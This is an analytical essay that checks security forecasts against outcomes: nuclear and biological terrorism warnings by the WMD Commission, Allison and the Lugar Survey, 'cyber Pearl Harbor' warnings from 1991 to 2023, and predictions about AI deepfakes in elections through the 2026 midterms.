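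If "more likely than not" means 55%, the squared difference between the commission's forecast and the outcome is 0.30 if the ricin letters don't count as an attack and 0.20 if they do. A forecast so close to 50% cannot score very well or very badly, so the outcome alone is weak evidence of overconfidence. Two facts available in 2008 are better reasons to doubt the forecast. Past attacks had been rare and mostly small, and the commissioners gave no argument for their estimate.

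### Graham Allison's deadlines

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and one of the nine commissioners, had been forecasting nuclear terrorism since at least 1995. The Cato Institute's critic, drawing on the political scientist John Mueller, quoted Allison's 1995 forecast and noted that he had made a ten-year forecast in 2004 and repeated it in 2006 without shortening the period.

| Year | Forecast | Deadline | Condition |
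|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "Every reason to anticipate" nuclear terrorism against American targets | End of the 1990s | No "determined program of action" |
| 2004 | Attack on the United States more likely than not | About 2014 | Washington does not change course |
| 2008 | "Nuclear 9/11" more likely than not | 2014 | Governments "stay on autopilot" |
| 2018 | Attack somewhere in the world at least 51% likely | End of 2024 | None stated |

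The 2004 wording comes from Allison's *How to Stop Nuclear Terror* (2004), and the 2008 wording from Allison's Washington Times article *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*. *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?* still gave 2014 as the deadline, so the deadline did not move every time. All four deadlines passed without a nuclear attack by terrorists.

Unlike most people who issue such warnings, Allison bet on the forecast, staking $51 against colleagues' $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before 31 December 2014. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) reported being happy to lose but stood by the original odds, arguing that a coin weighted to land heads 51% of the time will often land tails, so one decade without an attack proves very little. Allison argued that it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack to show statistically that the estimate was wrong.

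Allison was right that one decade is too short for a useful test, but exaggerated how long such a test would take. Suppose the chance of an attack is either Allison's 51% per decade or 5%. A decade without an attack would then have a 49% chance under Allison's estimate and a 95% chance under the lower one. For two such decades in a row, the chances would be 24% and 90% respectively. Someone who began by finding the two estimates equally plausible should, after both decades, give Allison's only about a one-in-five chance of being right, which is a large drop but not a refutation.

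The more extreme a forecast is, the sooner events can show it to be wrong. According to Allison's 2008 article, Richard Garwin, the physicist who had served on the Rumsfeld Commission, told Congress in March 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such explosion was 11% over the next ten years and about 1% over the next nineteen.

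Allison also wrote in 2018 that it hardly mattered whether the odds were 51% or 15%, because an attack would do so much damage and the precautions were fairly cheap. This is a reasonable argument for the precautions, but it is also an argument against saying 51%. A forecast of 15% would have justified the same spending and, since no attack occurred, would have had a squared gap of 0.02 instead of 0.26.

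### The Lugar Survey

Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had already collected much more detailed forecasts. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), he sent questions to 132 security specialists in late 2004 and early 2005 and received 85 replies. He excluded serving administration officials and warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. The experts estimated the percentage chance of four kinds of attack over five and ten years. The table shows the ten-year estimates, with squared gaps calculated from the average estimates.

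| Event | Average | Median | Squared gap if no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack involving a nuclear explosion | 29.2% | 20% | 0.09 |
| Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 32.6% | 20% | 0.11 |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 30.5% | 15% | 0.09 |
| Dirty bomb affecting "a major portion of a city" | 39.8% | 40% | 0.16 |

The averages add up to about 1.3, so the experts as a group expected one or two of these four events by 2015. The actual number was zero or one, depending on whether the Syrian sarin attack counts.

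Under the survey's wording, the count appears to be zero. The nuclear question covers an attack by anyone, and a separate question covers whether terrorists or a government would be more likely to carry it out. But the chemical question is limited to a "terrorist attack", which excludes a government's army firing rockets in a civil war. A closer case is the series of truck bombs to which insurgents in Iraq added chlorine in 2006 and 2007. The gas sickened hundreds of people, but the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths, so these attacks probably do not count either.

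With no events, the Brier score for the four averages is 0.11. If the Syrian attack counts, the squared gap for the chemical question rises from 0.09 to 0.48, and the Brier score nearly doubles to 0.21. That is slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but slightly worse than the 0.19 for answering 25%, the observed frequency in that case, every time. The medians score 0.07 with no events and 0.24 with one. The medians are mostly lower than the averages because a few alarmed respondents pulled the averages up. Four people, for example, put the ten-year chance of a nuclear attack at 100%.

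The low score of 0.11 does not prove skill, because good scores are easy to get on rare disasters. The absence of attacks, in turn, is only weak evidence that the experts exaggerated the risk. If their averages were exactly right and the four events were unrelated, there was still a 20% chance that none would happen. The events were in fact related, because the same groups might have attempted several of them and the same police work might have stopped them. Lugar allowed for this and put the combined ten-year risk at "as much as 70%", which leaves at least a 30% chance of no attack.

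The same experts were too pessimistic about nuclear proliferation. On average, they expected four new countries to get nuclear weapons within ten years and 7.5 within twenty. North Korea tested a weapon in 2006 and was still the only new nuclear state in early 2025. Only eight of the 77 people who answered the ten-year question had expected fewer than two new nuclear states, so nearly all the forecasts were too high, although this is a single outcome.

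The survey also makes the commission's headline look high. Over five years, the experts' average estimates were 16.4% for a nuclear attack and 19.7% for a major biological one. The chance of at least one of the two was therefore no more than 36%, and about 33% if the two were independent. Three years later the commission put the chance of a similar pair of dangers above 50%. Part of the difference may come from the commission's looser definition, since the survey asked about biological attacks that killed many people. Lugar's readers could see what each figure covered because the survey gave one for each type of attack, whereas the commission gave a single figure for everything from a poisoned letter to a nuclear explosion.

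### Did the warning prevent the attack?

A warning can prevent the event it predicts if people act on it. Suppose officials correctly put the risk of an attack at 60% and governments respond with measures that cut it to 20%. The attack will then probably not happen, but that is no reason to think the 60% estimate was wrong. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Mueller treated this as typical alarmism, but Allison (2009) defended the warning on similar grounds, arguing that it had spurred action.

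To make this case, a defender of *World at Risk* would need to identify a plot or weapons programme that had a real chance of success before the end of 2013. They would also need to show that governments stopped it through measures they took after December 2008, partly because of the warning.

The known plots provide little support for the forecasts. Al-Qaeda's anthrax project was serious, but the invasion of Afghanistan disrupted it seven years before the commission reported. In November 2011 the FBI arrested four men in Georgia who had discussed attacking people with ricin, but they had not made any. Allison's 2018 article mentions the failed attacks on a Detroit-bound airliner in 2009 and on Times Square in 2010, both of which used ordinary explosives. Intelligence agencies may have stopped something worse in secret, but outsiders cannot check that.

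The evidence of preventive work is better for nuclear materials. Obama and other leaders held four summits on nuclear security from 2010 to 2016, and the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 38 in 2009 to 24. Ukraine had given up enough material for about 15 bombs by March 2012, two years before Russia invaded Crimea. Earlier warnings may have helped, since Allison reports that Obama had read Allison's 2004 book on nuclear terrorism as a young senator. These measures probably reduced the danger, but no public evidence shows that terrorists were about to obtain the material, and the commission had considered nuclear terrorism less likely than biological terrorism.

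The commission itself said the government had not done enough about biological terrorism, the likelier threat. In its 2010 report card, it gave the government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack, and Graham and Talent wrote that the overall risk had "continued to grow" since 2008. Earlier spending does not show that the government did enough either. Federal agencies had already spent or allocated nearly $50 billion for civilian biodefence between 2001 and 2008, and the commissioners knew this when they made their forecast. Only a large change after 2008 could have met the forecast's condition.

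The report card therefore makes the biological part of the forecast more testable than was perhaps intended. According to the report card, the world had not acted decisively in the first 14 months, so the warning still applied. This evidence is incomplete, because the report card graded only the United States, the F concerned the response to an attack more than its prevention, and nearly four years of the forecast period remained. Allison's later view also weakens the defence. In 2018 he weighed all the precautions of the previous 13 years against the new dangers and concluded that the United States had been "running faster" but "falling further behind", and that the odds of a nuclear attack were still better than even. If he was right, the precautions cannot explain why the earlier forecast failed.

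A simpler explanation is that these attacks are very hard to carry out. The commissioners themselves had described the technical obstacles, and Allison later called organizational capability the terrorists' "Achilles' heel".

The condition "unless the world acts" makes the forecast hard to refute, because only inaction followed by no attack would count against it. Even then the forecast could have been sound, since "more likely than not" allows for nearly a 50% chance of no attack. In 2010 Graham and Talent added that "fortuitous circumstances" might reduce the risk. The Arms Control Association and the Cato Institute's critic both quoted the forecast without its "unless", so many readers never saw the condition.

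The defence is more convincing for Kennedy's warning. Lewis writes that the Gilpatric Report, an official study from 1965, arguably changed American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons permanently. *World at Risk* lists Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil and Libya as having abandoned weapons programmes, and counts another 20 countries that considered the bomb and decided against it. Historians can study why each of them stopped and how much American pressure contributed. By contrast, nobody has identified a comparable terrorist programme that governments stopped after the commission warned that it expected an attack by 2013.

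## Warnings of a catastrophic cyberattack, 1991–2023

American officials have warned since the 1990s of an "electronic", "digital" or "cyber" Pearl Harbor, a surprise attack through computer networks that would be as devastating as Japan's 1941 attack on the US naval base in Hawaii. The commission that warned of nuclear and biological terrorism gave a deadline and a rough probability, but most officials who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor gave neither. In the same years, American intelligence agencies published judgements that were more precise and much less alarming.

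### From "electronic Pearl Harbor" to "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Winn Schwartau, a computer security writer, used the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in testimony to a House subcommittee in June 1991, and officials soon took it up. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traced the analogy from 1991 to 2016 and found that government officials did the most to spread it. They nearly always used it to mean catastrophic physical damage, but they were often vague about who would attack and often lacked supporting evidence.

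In January 1997 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the country might one day face a catastrophic cyberattack. The task force wanted the Pentagon to spend $3 billion over five years on stronger networks, according to Government Executive (1997). The only date it gave was 2005. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Coming Cyberwar* describes this as a forecast of the capability for attacks, so the task force did not predict when one would happen.

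Two other officials made stronger statements in 1998. Deputy defense secretary John Hamre said that an electronic Pearl Harbor was a matter of when, not if, according to *Hamre To Hill* (Donnelly and Crawley, 1999). His statement implies near-certainty, but without a deadline it can never turn out to be wrong. In December, on the anniversary of the Japanese attack, White House coordinator Richard Clarke said that an attack would be "much, much worse than Pearl Harbor", according to the USIS Washington File's *Excerpts* (1998). His sentence began "If an attack comes today", so he was estimating the damage, not the likelihood.

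George Smith, an early critic, examined the evidence behind these warnings in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (1998), an article in the policy journal Issues in Science and Technology. The most widely quoted statistic was that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The Pentagon had received about 500 reports, and its analysts multiplied by 500 because they assumed that people reported only 0.2% of break-ins. Hamre had also described a 1997 exercise in which government hackers proved that they could take down the power system. Smith objected that the Pentagon would not release the proof.

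Defense Secretary Leon Panetta gave the best-known warning in a speech to business executives in New York on 11 October 2012. He said attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate a city's water or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country (Lawfare, *SecDef Panetta Speech on Cybersecurity*). He warned that several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, "could be a cyber Pearl Harbor", causing destruction and loss of life. He called the time "a pre-9/11 moment" and urged Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill.

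Panetta's factual claims were more modest. He said that intruders had gained access to some of the computers that control American infrastructure, and that a virus called Shamoon had wiped more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company two months earlier. Both claims concern what attackers could do, but to judge the risk of a national catastrophe, a listener also needed to know how likely capable attackers were to try. Panetta said that intruders were seeking tools to "cause panic and destruction and even the loss of life" and that "the attackers are plotting", but he did not say how likely they were to attack. An op-ed republished by the Brookings Institution, *Pentagon Chief Reveals 'Classified' Cyber Threats … That You Read in August*, called the speech "another helping of heated rhetoric".

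### The written assessments

On 12 March 2013, five months after Panetta's speech, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, gave Congress the annual written threat assessment on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies. It listed cyber threats first. In the main passage, reprinted in Mondaq's *Cyberattacks ranked as top global threat to US national security*, the agencies saw only "a remote chance" of a major attack on American infrastructure in the next two years that would cause "long-term, wide-scale disruption of services, such as a regional power outage".

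This judgement specifies an event, a target, a deadline and a probability. The agencies reasoned that most attackers would lack the skill to cause physical damage or get around safeguards such as manual overrides, and that Russia and China had the skill but were unlikely to use it "outside of a military conflict or crisis". They thought it more plausible that less advanced attackers would strike in retaliation, or that a crude attack would do unexpected damage by spreading from one network to others.

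Clapper left the "remote chance" out of his spoken remarks that day. According to the Government Printing Office's hearing transcript, he told senators that it was "hard to overemphasize" the significance of the cyber threat, which put "all sectors of our country at risk". Keith Alexander, who headed both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command, did much the same before another committee that week. Asked whether an attack on infrastructure could do at least as much damage as the attacks of 11 September 2001, he said that he thought it would. But GBH's *Is all the talk about cyberwarfare just hype* (2013) reported that his written testimony expressed "some confidence in our ability to deter major state-on-state attacks".

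The spoken and written statements do not strictly contradict each other, since an attack can be both catastrophic and very unlikely. But someone who heard only the speeches would have learned about the damage and not the odds. *Intelligence official cites threat of cyberattacks on U.S*, a New York Times article by Mazzetti and Shane excerpted by the Atlantic Council, opened with the warning that a cyberattack could cripple the country's infrastructure and economy, and gave the "remote chance" in the next paragraph.

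By 2015 Clapper was making the less alarming case in speech as well as in writing. In February he told senators that a "cyber armageddon" was something to prepare for, but that the reality was a "constant and expanding barrage" of smaller attacks, as Nextgov's *DNI worries about cumulative, not catastrophic, cyber threat* (2015) reported. Clapper (2015) repeated his written assessment that September in *Worldwide Cyber Threats*. He expected "low-to-moderate level" attacks whose costs would add up, and called the likelihood of a catastrophic attack "from any particular actor" remote.

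That last phrase makes the judgement weaker than it looks. If ten actors each had an independent 3% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack, the chance of at least one such attack would be 26%. Clapper also replaced the two-year deadline he gave in 2013 with "at this time", which is too vague to score.

| Date | Official | Form | Event | Deadline | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | Panetta | Speech | Cyber Pearl Harbor | None | "Could" |
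| March 2013 | Clapper | Written | Long, wide-scale loss of services | Two years | "Remote chance" |
| March 2013 | Alexander | Spoken | Damage as great as 9/11 | None | None |
| November 2014 | Rogers | Spoken | Many deaths or tens of billions in losses | 2025 | "When", not "if" |
| September 2015 | Clapper | Written | Catastrophic attack by any one actor | None | "Remote" |

### Outcomes

The 2013 forecast came true, as no cyberattack caused a long, wide-scale loss of services in the United States by March 2015. If "remote" meant about 3%, the forecast's squared error is about 0.001. This is only weak evidence of skill, because even if the real chance of an attack had been 30%, there would have been a 70% chance of no attack.

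The agencies' more detailed expectations are better evidence that they understood the threat. They had described retaliatory attacks by less advanced states. Iranian hackers attacked the Las Vegas Sands casino company in February 2014, and North Korea wiped computers at Sony Pictures that November, shortly before the release of a comedy about assassinating its leader. The agencies had also written that such intruders "could access" poorly protected control systems but would probably do little with that access. In 2013 an Iranian hacker got into the control system of a small dam in Rye, New York, but could not have opened its gate because it was disconnected for maintenance. Only the "probably" forecast can be scored, but these incidents fit the pattern the agencies expected.

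The most serious incidents came later. The table lists four, none of which depended on the AI tools that feature in more recent warnings.

| Incident | Attacker | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Russian military intelligence | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Russian military intelligence | The city lost about a fifth of its power | About one hour |
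| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian military intelligence | More than $10 billion in damage worldwide, by a White House estimate | Weeks at the worst-hit companies |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Criminals | Shutdown of a pipeline carrying about 45% of the US East Coast's fuel | Five days until restart |

The Ukrainian power cuts proved that Panetta, Alexander and others had been right that hackers could cut off electricity. In 2015 they took over the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers remotely. But engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, the kind of manual override that the 2013 assessment had named as an obstacle. Russia was already fighting Ukraine, so the attacks also fit the agencies' view that an advanced state would launch such an attack only in a conflict. Neither power cut was close to the long regional outage that officials feared.

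NotPetya is harder to fit into either account. Russian hackers hid the program, which made computers unusable, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread around the world, partly through a hacking tool leaked from the NSA, and crippled companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Officials had anticipated parts of this in the written assessments. The agencies warned in 2013 that a weakness in one place "might spill over" into others, and Clapper (2014), in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, expected attacks that delete data to become more likely. In 2015 Clapper described Russian hackers who had slipped malicious software into suppliers' legitimate updates. But NotPetya alone cost $10 billion, far more than "low-to-moderate", so Clapper was too reassuring about the size of the largest attack.

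NotPetya also counts against the early sceptics. Smith argued in 1998 that viruses made poor weapons because they spread unpredictably and could infect friends as well as enemies. He thought that if someone did use a few in a war, it was "quite likely that no one would notice". He was right that viruses are hard to control, but wrong to expect them to do little harm as a result.

The Colonial Pipeline attack supports the warnings that infrastructure was vulnerable, but not the warnings about who would attack it or why. A criminal group encrypted data on the company's business computers and demanded a ransom. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and paid about $4.4 million. Filling stations in the Southeast ran out of fuel, partly because drivers were panic buying. In 2013 the agencies had warned that unsophisticated attacks might have "significant outcomes due to unexpected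 system configurations and mistakes", which describes the episode better than any of Panetta's scenarios.

Most of the harm was of a kind the Pearl Harbor analogy left out. In 2014, thieves took the details of 56 million payment cards from the retailer Home Depot. Hackers also stole 21.5 million records from the US government's personnel office, including information from background checks, in a breach that officials discovered in 2015. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, later became one of the costliest threats. According to Allianz Commercial (2026), a ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 affected more than 5,000 organizations and cost up to £2.1 billion.

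The agencies did better than the speechmakers, but they also missed threats. Clapper's September 2015 statement covers card theft, identity theft and healthcare fraud but does not mention ransomware. Clapper suggested that attackers might increasingly alter data instead of stealing or deleting it, which has not become a leading source of harm. The statement mentions propaganda as a tool of the Islamic State and as one duty of a planned Russian cyber command, but it does not warn that Russian hackers would interfere in the 2016 US presidential election by leaking stolen emails. Lawson and Middleton note that many people have since blamed the focus on a cyber Pearl Harbor for drawing the country's attention to the wrong threats.

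### The NSA director's bet

Admiral Mike Rogers, who succeeded Alexander at the NSA and Cyber Command, made the only well-known spoken forecast that included both a date and a measure of damage. His forecast came from a Pew Research Center (2014) survey, which asked 1,642 people whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would have done "widespread harm" to a country's security and its ability to protect its population. Pew defined widespread harm as significant loss of life or losses "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". *'Major' hacking attack in US looms* (Lever, 2014) reported that 61% answered yes. That figure is the share of experts who expected an attack, not the probability of one.

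At a House hearing that November, a congressman asked Rogers whether he shared this assessment. Rogers said that he did, that it was only a matter of "the 'when,' not the 'if'", and "I bet it happens before 2025" (NSA transcript, *Hearing of the House (Select) Intelligence Committee*, 2014).

Whether Rogers's forecast came true depends mainly on NotPetya. No cyberattack before 2025 killed large numbers of people, and NotPetya is usually considered the most expensive. Its estimated cost, just over $10 billion, is slightly short of "tens of billions", but the estimate is rough. If "when, not if" means 95%, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.90 on a strict reading, under which the forecast failed, and 0.0025 if NotPetya counts. Pew's question asked about harm to "a nation", not specifically the United States, which helps Rogers in one respect.

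The word "theft" in Pew's definition causes another problem. Earlier in the hearing, Rogers had said that cyber threats were already costing "hundreds of billions of dollars". If thefts by many hackers over many years could count as a major attack, his forecast had come true before he made it. Pew's question seems to be about a single attack, but doesn't specify this.

Rogers also said he "fully" expected that Cyber Command would have to help defend American infrastructure from an attack during his time in charge, which ended in May 2018. The forecast had a clear deadline, but orders to give such help are usually secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it came true.

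### Exaggeration or preparation?

Critics see three decades of exaggeration. Lawson and Middleton called the talk of doom "a dangerous distraction" in *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), a C4ISRNET article that accompanied their study. James Lewis, a cyber expert at a Washington think tank, told NPR in 2013 that when he asked "one of the leading hypers" of the threat, this person agreed that there would be no Pearl Harbor but wanted people to pay attention. If other speakers felt the same way, they were not giving their real estimates, and scoring their speeches as forecasts measures their exaggeration more than their judgement.

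There was also a good argument at the time that the attack would not come. A writer for The Strategist, an Australian security blog, pointed out that attackers would need to break into many networks and stay there undetected, possibly for years. Only a major state could do this, and it would have to expect retaliation with conventional weapons. The 2013 assessment relied on similar reasoning.

Officials can answer that foreign states have since done much of this preparatory work. In May 2023 Microsoft and the American and allied governments exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had broken into infrastructure networks in the United States, including on Guam, which has important military bases. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had kept its access to some of them for at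 least five years. Many of these networks held little worth stealing, and the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. The week before that report, Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, and the director of the FBI had testified about the threat to a House committee.

Volt Typhoon is strong evidence that the old warnings were right about capability. Panetta said in 2012 that intruders were inside some control systems, and Rogers told the 2014 hearing that more than one state could shut down basic services. Clapper gave the most accurate description in 2015, when he wrote that foreign hackers were "developing access" that they could quickly exploit "if an adversary's intent became hostile".

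The passing of time without an attack is weak evidence against a forecast with no deadline, because someone can always say the attack is still being prepared. But it does count against the more alarming readings of the speeches. If the chance of a catastrophic attack on the United States was 30% every two years, as a listener might have understood, the chance of none in the ten years from March 2013 was 17%, compared with 86% if the two-year chance was 3%. Counting the Colonial Pipeline attack as a catastrophe would change the result, but a five-day shutdown with no physical damage is far from what Panetta described.

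The discovery does not refute the agencies' "remote chance" either, because they had said that Russia and China were unlikely to attack outside a conflict or crisis. Their 2023 annual assessment kept that condition. They wrote that China would almost certainly consider aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure if it feared that a major war with the United States was imminent. "Almost certainly" applies only to considering an attack, and outsiders could not observe China's deliberations even if the crisis came.

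Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the closest thing to a test of the wartime forecast. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems on the first day and helped cause at least one more power cut that October, but missiles and drones did far more damage to the Ukrainian grid. This suggests that even in a major war, cyberattacks may be less destructive than the speeches implied. However, hacking might appeal more to China than to Russia, because China could not bomb American power stations without risking a much wider war.

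## Warnings about AI fakes in elections, 2022–2026

Warnings about elections come with a deadline, which most warnings about cyberattacks lacked. Officials worried mainly about deepfakes, which are recordings or pictures that AI has generated or altered to show people saying or doing things they never did. Their warnings often combined three claims: that people would make the fakes, that many voters would see them, and that some votes would change as a result. A deepfake can't change votes if nobody watches it, and even one that millions watch may not change any if those viewers have already decided how to vote.

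### What officials expected

American agencies' warnings before the 2024 elections were fairly restrained. In January 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps states protect their voting systems, judged that generative AI would probably not create new risks for that year's elections but might amplify existing ones. In May the Department of Homeland Security told law enforcement agencies that AI tools probably gave foreign and domestic actors better opportunities to interfere.

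The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, warned about generative AI in the first of a series of public bulletins, *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024*. Its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* reported that Russia and Iran were using the technology to influence American voters. In ODNI's *Election Security Update* of 21 October 2024, the agencies expected foreign influence efforts to intensify before Election Day, with some of the social media posts "likely to be AI-generated or -enhanced". That was a safe forecast, since Russia and Iran had been producing such material for months.

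These statements are mostly about making fakes. In September, ODNI also said the danger to the election would depend on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools without detection, build sophisticated models of their own, and get the results to the right people. It gave no probability that they would do any of these things.

The UK government made a bolder forecast in October 2023, in the assessment that also covered automated hacking. It ranked digital risks, such as fraud and cyberattacks, as the most likely and most harmful up to 2025, and said that risks to "political systems and societies" would grow in that period, "becoming as significant as digital risks". It used "will" instead of a term from the probability yardstick, and did not explain how to compare the significance of a fraud with that of a political lie. This makes the forecast hard to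 score, but later evidence can still support or undermine its ranking.

### The 90% figure

The most quoted number in this debate comes from *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes and crime by Europol, the European Union's police agency. The report said "experts" estimated that "as much as 90%" of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Its footnote cited Nina Schick's 2020 book, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*.

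The claim changed each time someone repeated it. Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* followed the footnote back to the book. Schick had interviewed Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video. Riparbelli thought synthetic video might make up as much as 90% of all video in as little as three to five years.

| Where it appeared | Who made the forecast | Share of what | Deadline |
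|---|---|---|---|
| Schick's book, 2020 | One company head | Video | 2023–2025 at the earliest |
| Europol, 2022 | "Experts" | Online content | 2026 |
| The New York Times, 2023 | "Some experts" | Online content | "Within a few years" |

A remark about video by one businessman with a product to sell had become an estimate by several experts about video, text and pictures. As Reason points out, the phrase "as much as" also makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because any share between zero and 90% fits it.

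Measurements from 2025 show that the share of web content counted as AI-generated depends heavily on the definition. The marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 English-language articles through an AI detector and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of it to AI. By that definition, AI had been producing about half of new articles since late 2024. Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, tested 900,000 new web pages from April 2025. It found some AI text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-generated. Neither firm measured video, which was the subject of the original forecast, and AI detectors make mistakes.

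Europol's definition is even broader because it includes media "manipulated" with AI, which, read literally, could cover a photograph that a phone has automatically sharpened. Europol also acknowledged that most synthetic media served harmless purposes such as gaming. Even if the 90% figure were correct, it would therefore be very weak evidence about deception in elections. It also would not measure what people see, since Graphite found that about 86% of the articles in Google's search results were still written by humans.

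### The elections of 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from the year's elections around the world. They judged whether the maker of each meant to deceive and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

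Of the 78 cases in the database, 39 were not deceptive. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. Each of the other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using actors, voice impersonators or ordinary editing software. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI. In the News Literacy Project's collection of false claims about the American election, fakes made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-generated ones.

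WIRED could list only the fakes that somebody had noticed, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, started a few months earlier, had 133 entries. Neither list measures how many votes the fakes changed. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse", so they were partly judging their own prediction. They had to correct an early version of the essay, which said that most of the uses were not deceptive. Still, the cost estimates are good evidence that AI gave most of these deceivers little that they could not have got without it.

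The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, found similarly small numbers when it monitored European elections that summer. It counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no clear evidence that any of them had affected an election result, though it worried about confusion among voters and abuse of candidates.

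The best-known American case was a robocall in January 2024 that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The New Orleans magician who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the call $6 million. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of that autumn's biggest falsehoods, the stories about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

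American intelligence agencies saw more activity than these lists suggest. In September ODNI reported that Russia had generated the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, though some of it had spread further than the rest. Iran had used AI to write posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. China had used AI newsreaders to stir up arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion but was not trying to influence the result. One of the most memorable Russian fakes was a video, staged rather than generated with AI, in which a woman claimed that Vice President Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident. Michigan Public (2024) reported that an ODNI official called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool".

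That judgement has held up well. In a classified assessment completed in 2025, the agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the election, according to sources cited in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). They did find influence campaigns by Russia, Iran and China. American agencies generally use "interference" for attacks on the voting process itself, such as hacking, and "influence" for attempts to change people's minds. The finding therefore may not address whether propaganda changed any votes, which is very hard to measure.

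The British forecast did worse. AI-enabled digital fraud had clear victims by 2025. In early 2024, for example, criminals used a deepfaked video call to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. The best case for equally serious political harm is Romania, whose constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024. The court mentioned undisclosed use of AI, but the main evidence concerned a coordinated TikTok campaign and undeclared funding, not fake recordings. The forecast also warned about declining trust in government. That may have happened without any effect on election results, but researchers would struggle to separate the effect of AI from the other reasons people distrust governments.

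### From the elections of 2025 to the midterms of 2026

Deepfakes targeted candidates more directly in 2025. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's mayoral campaign posted and then deleted an AI-generated advertisement that showed criminals endorsing Zohran Mamdani, who won in November.

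The larger change came in the American midterm elections of November 2026. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made advertisements, with about $20 million spent on them. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 164 by September, with spending just under $80 million. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the count reached 220 in October, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave the final total and reported that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

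The prediction, made in 2023, that AI content would flood American campaigns thus came true about two years late. But the spending doesn't measure deception, because the Wesleyan Media Project counts any advertisement that AI generated or enhanced, whether or not it could fool anyone. The project also misses advertisements in which nobody spotted the AI. In September, 69% of the advertisements it had found carried no notice that AI was involved.

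Many of the advertisements were closer to cartoons than to forgeries. In one, the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico appeared to wear a dress and sing about transgender children to a tune from *The Sound of Music*. Another showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) argues that political consultants, influencers and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious or flattering because hidden deception carries legal and reputational risks. Kapoor and Narayanan instead emphasize that the hard part has always been distributing a fake, not making one. Campaigns with advertising budgets can pay for distribution, so this difficulty protects the public less from them than from an anonymous foreign account.

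Voters saw some of this material. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that the Talarico song had millions of views by June. Yet Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the seat. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Talarico's win is weak evidence about the ads' effect, because he might have won by more without them. A proper test would compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads.

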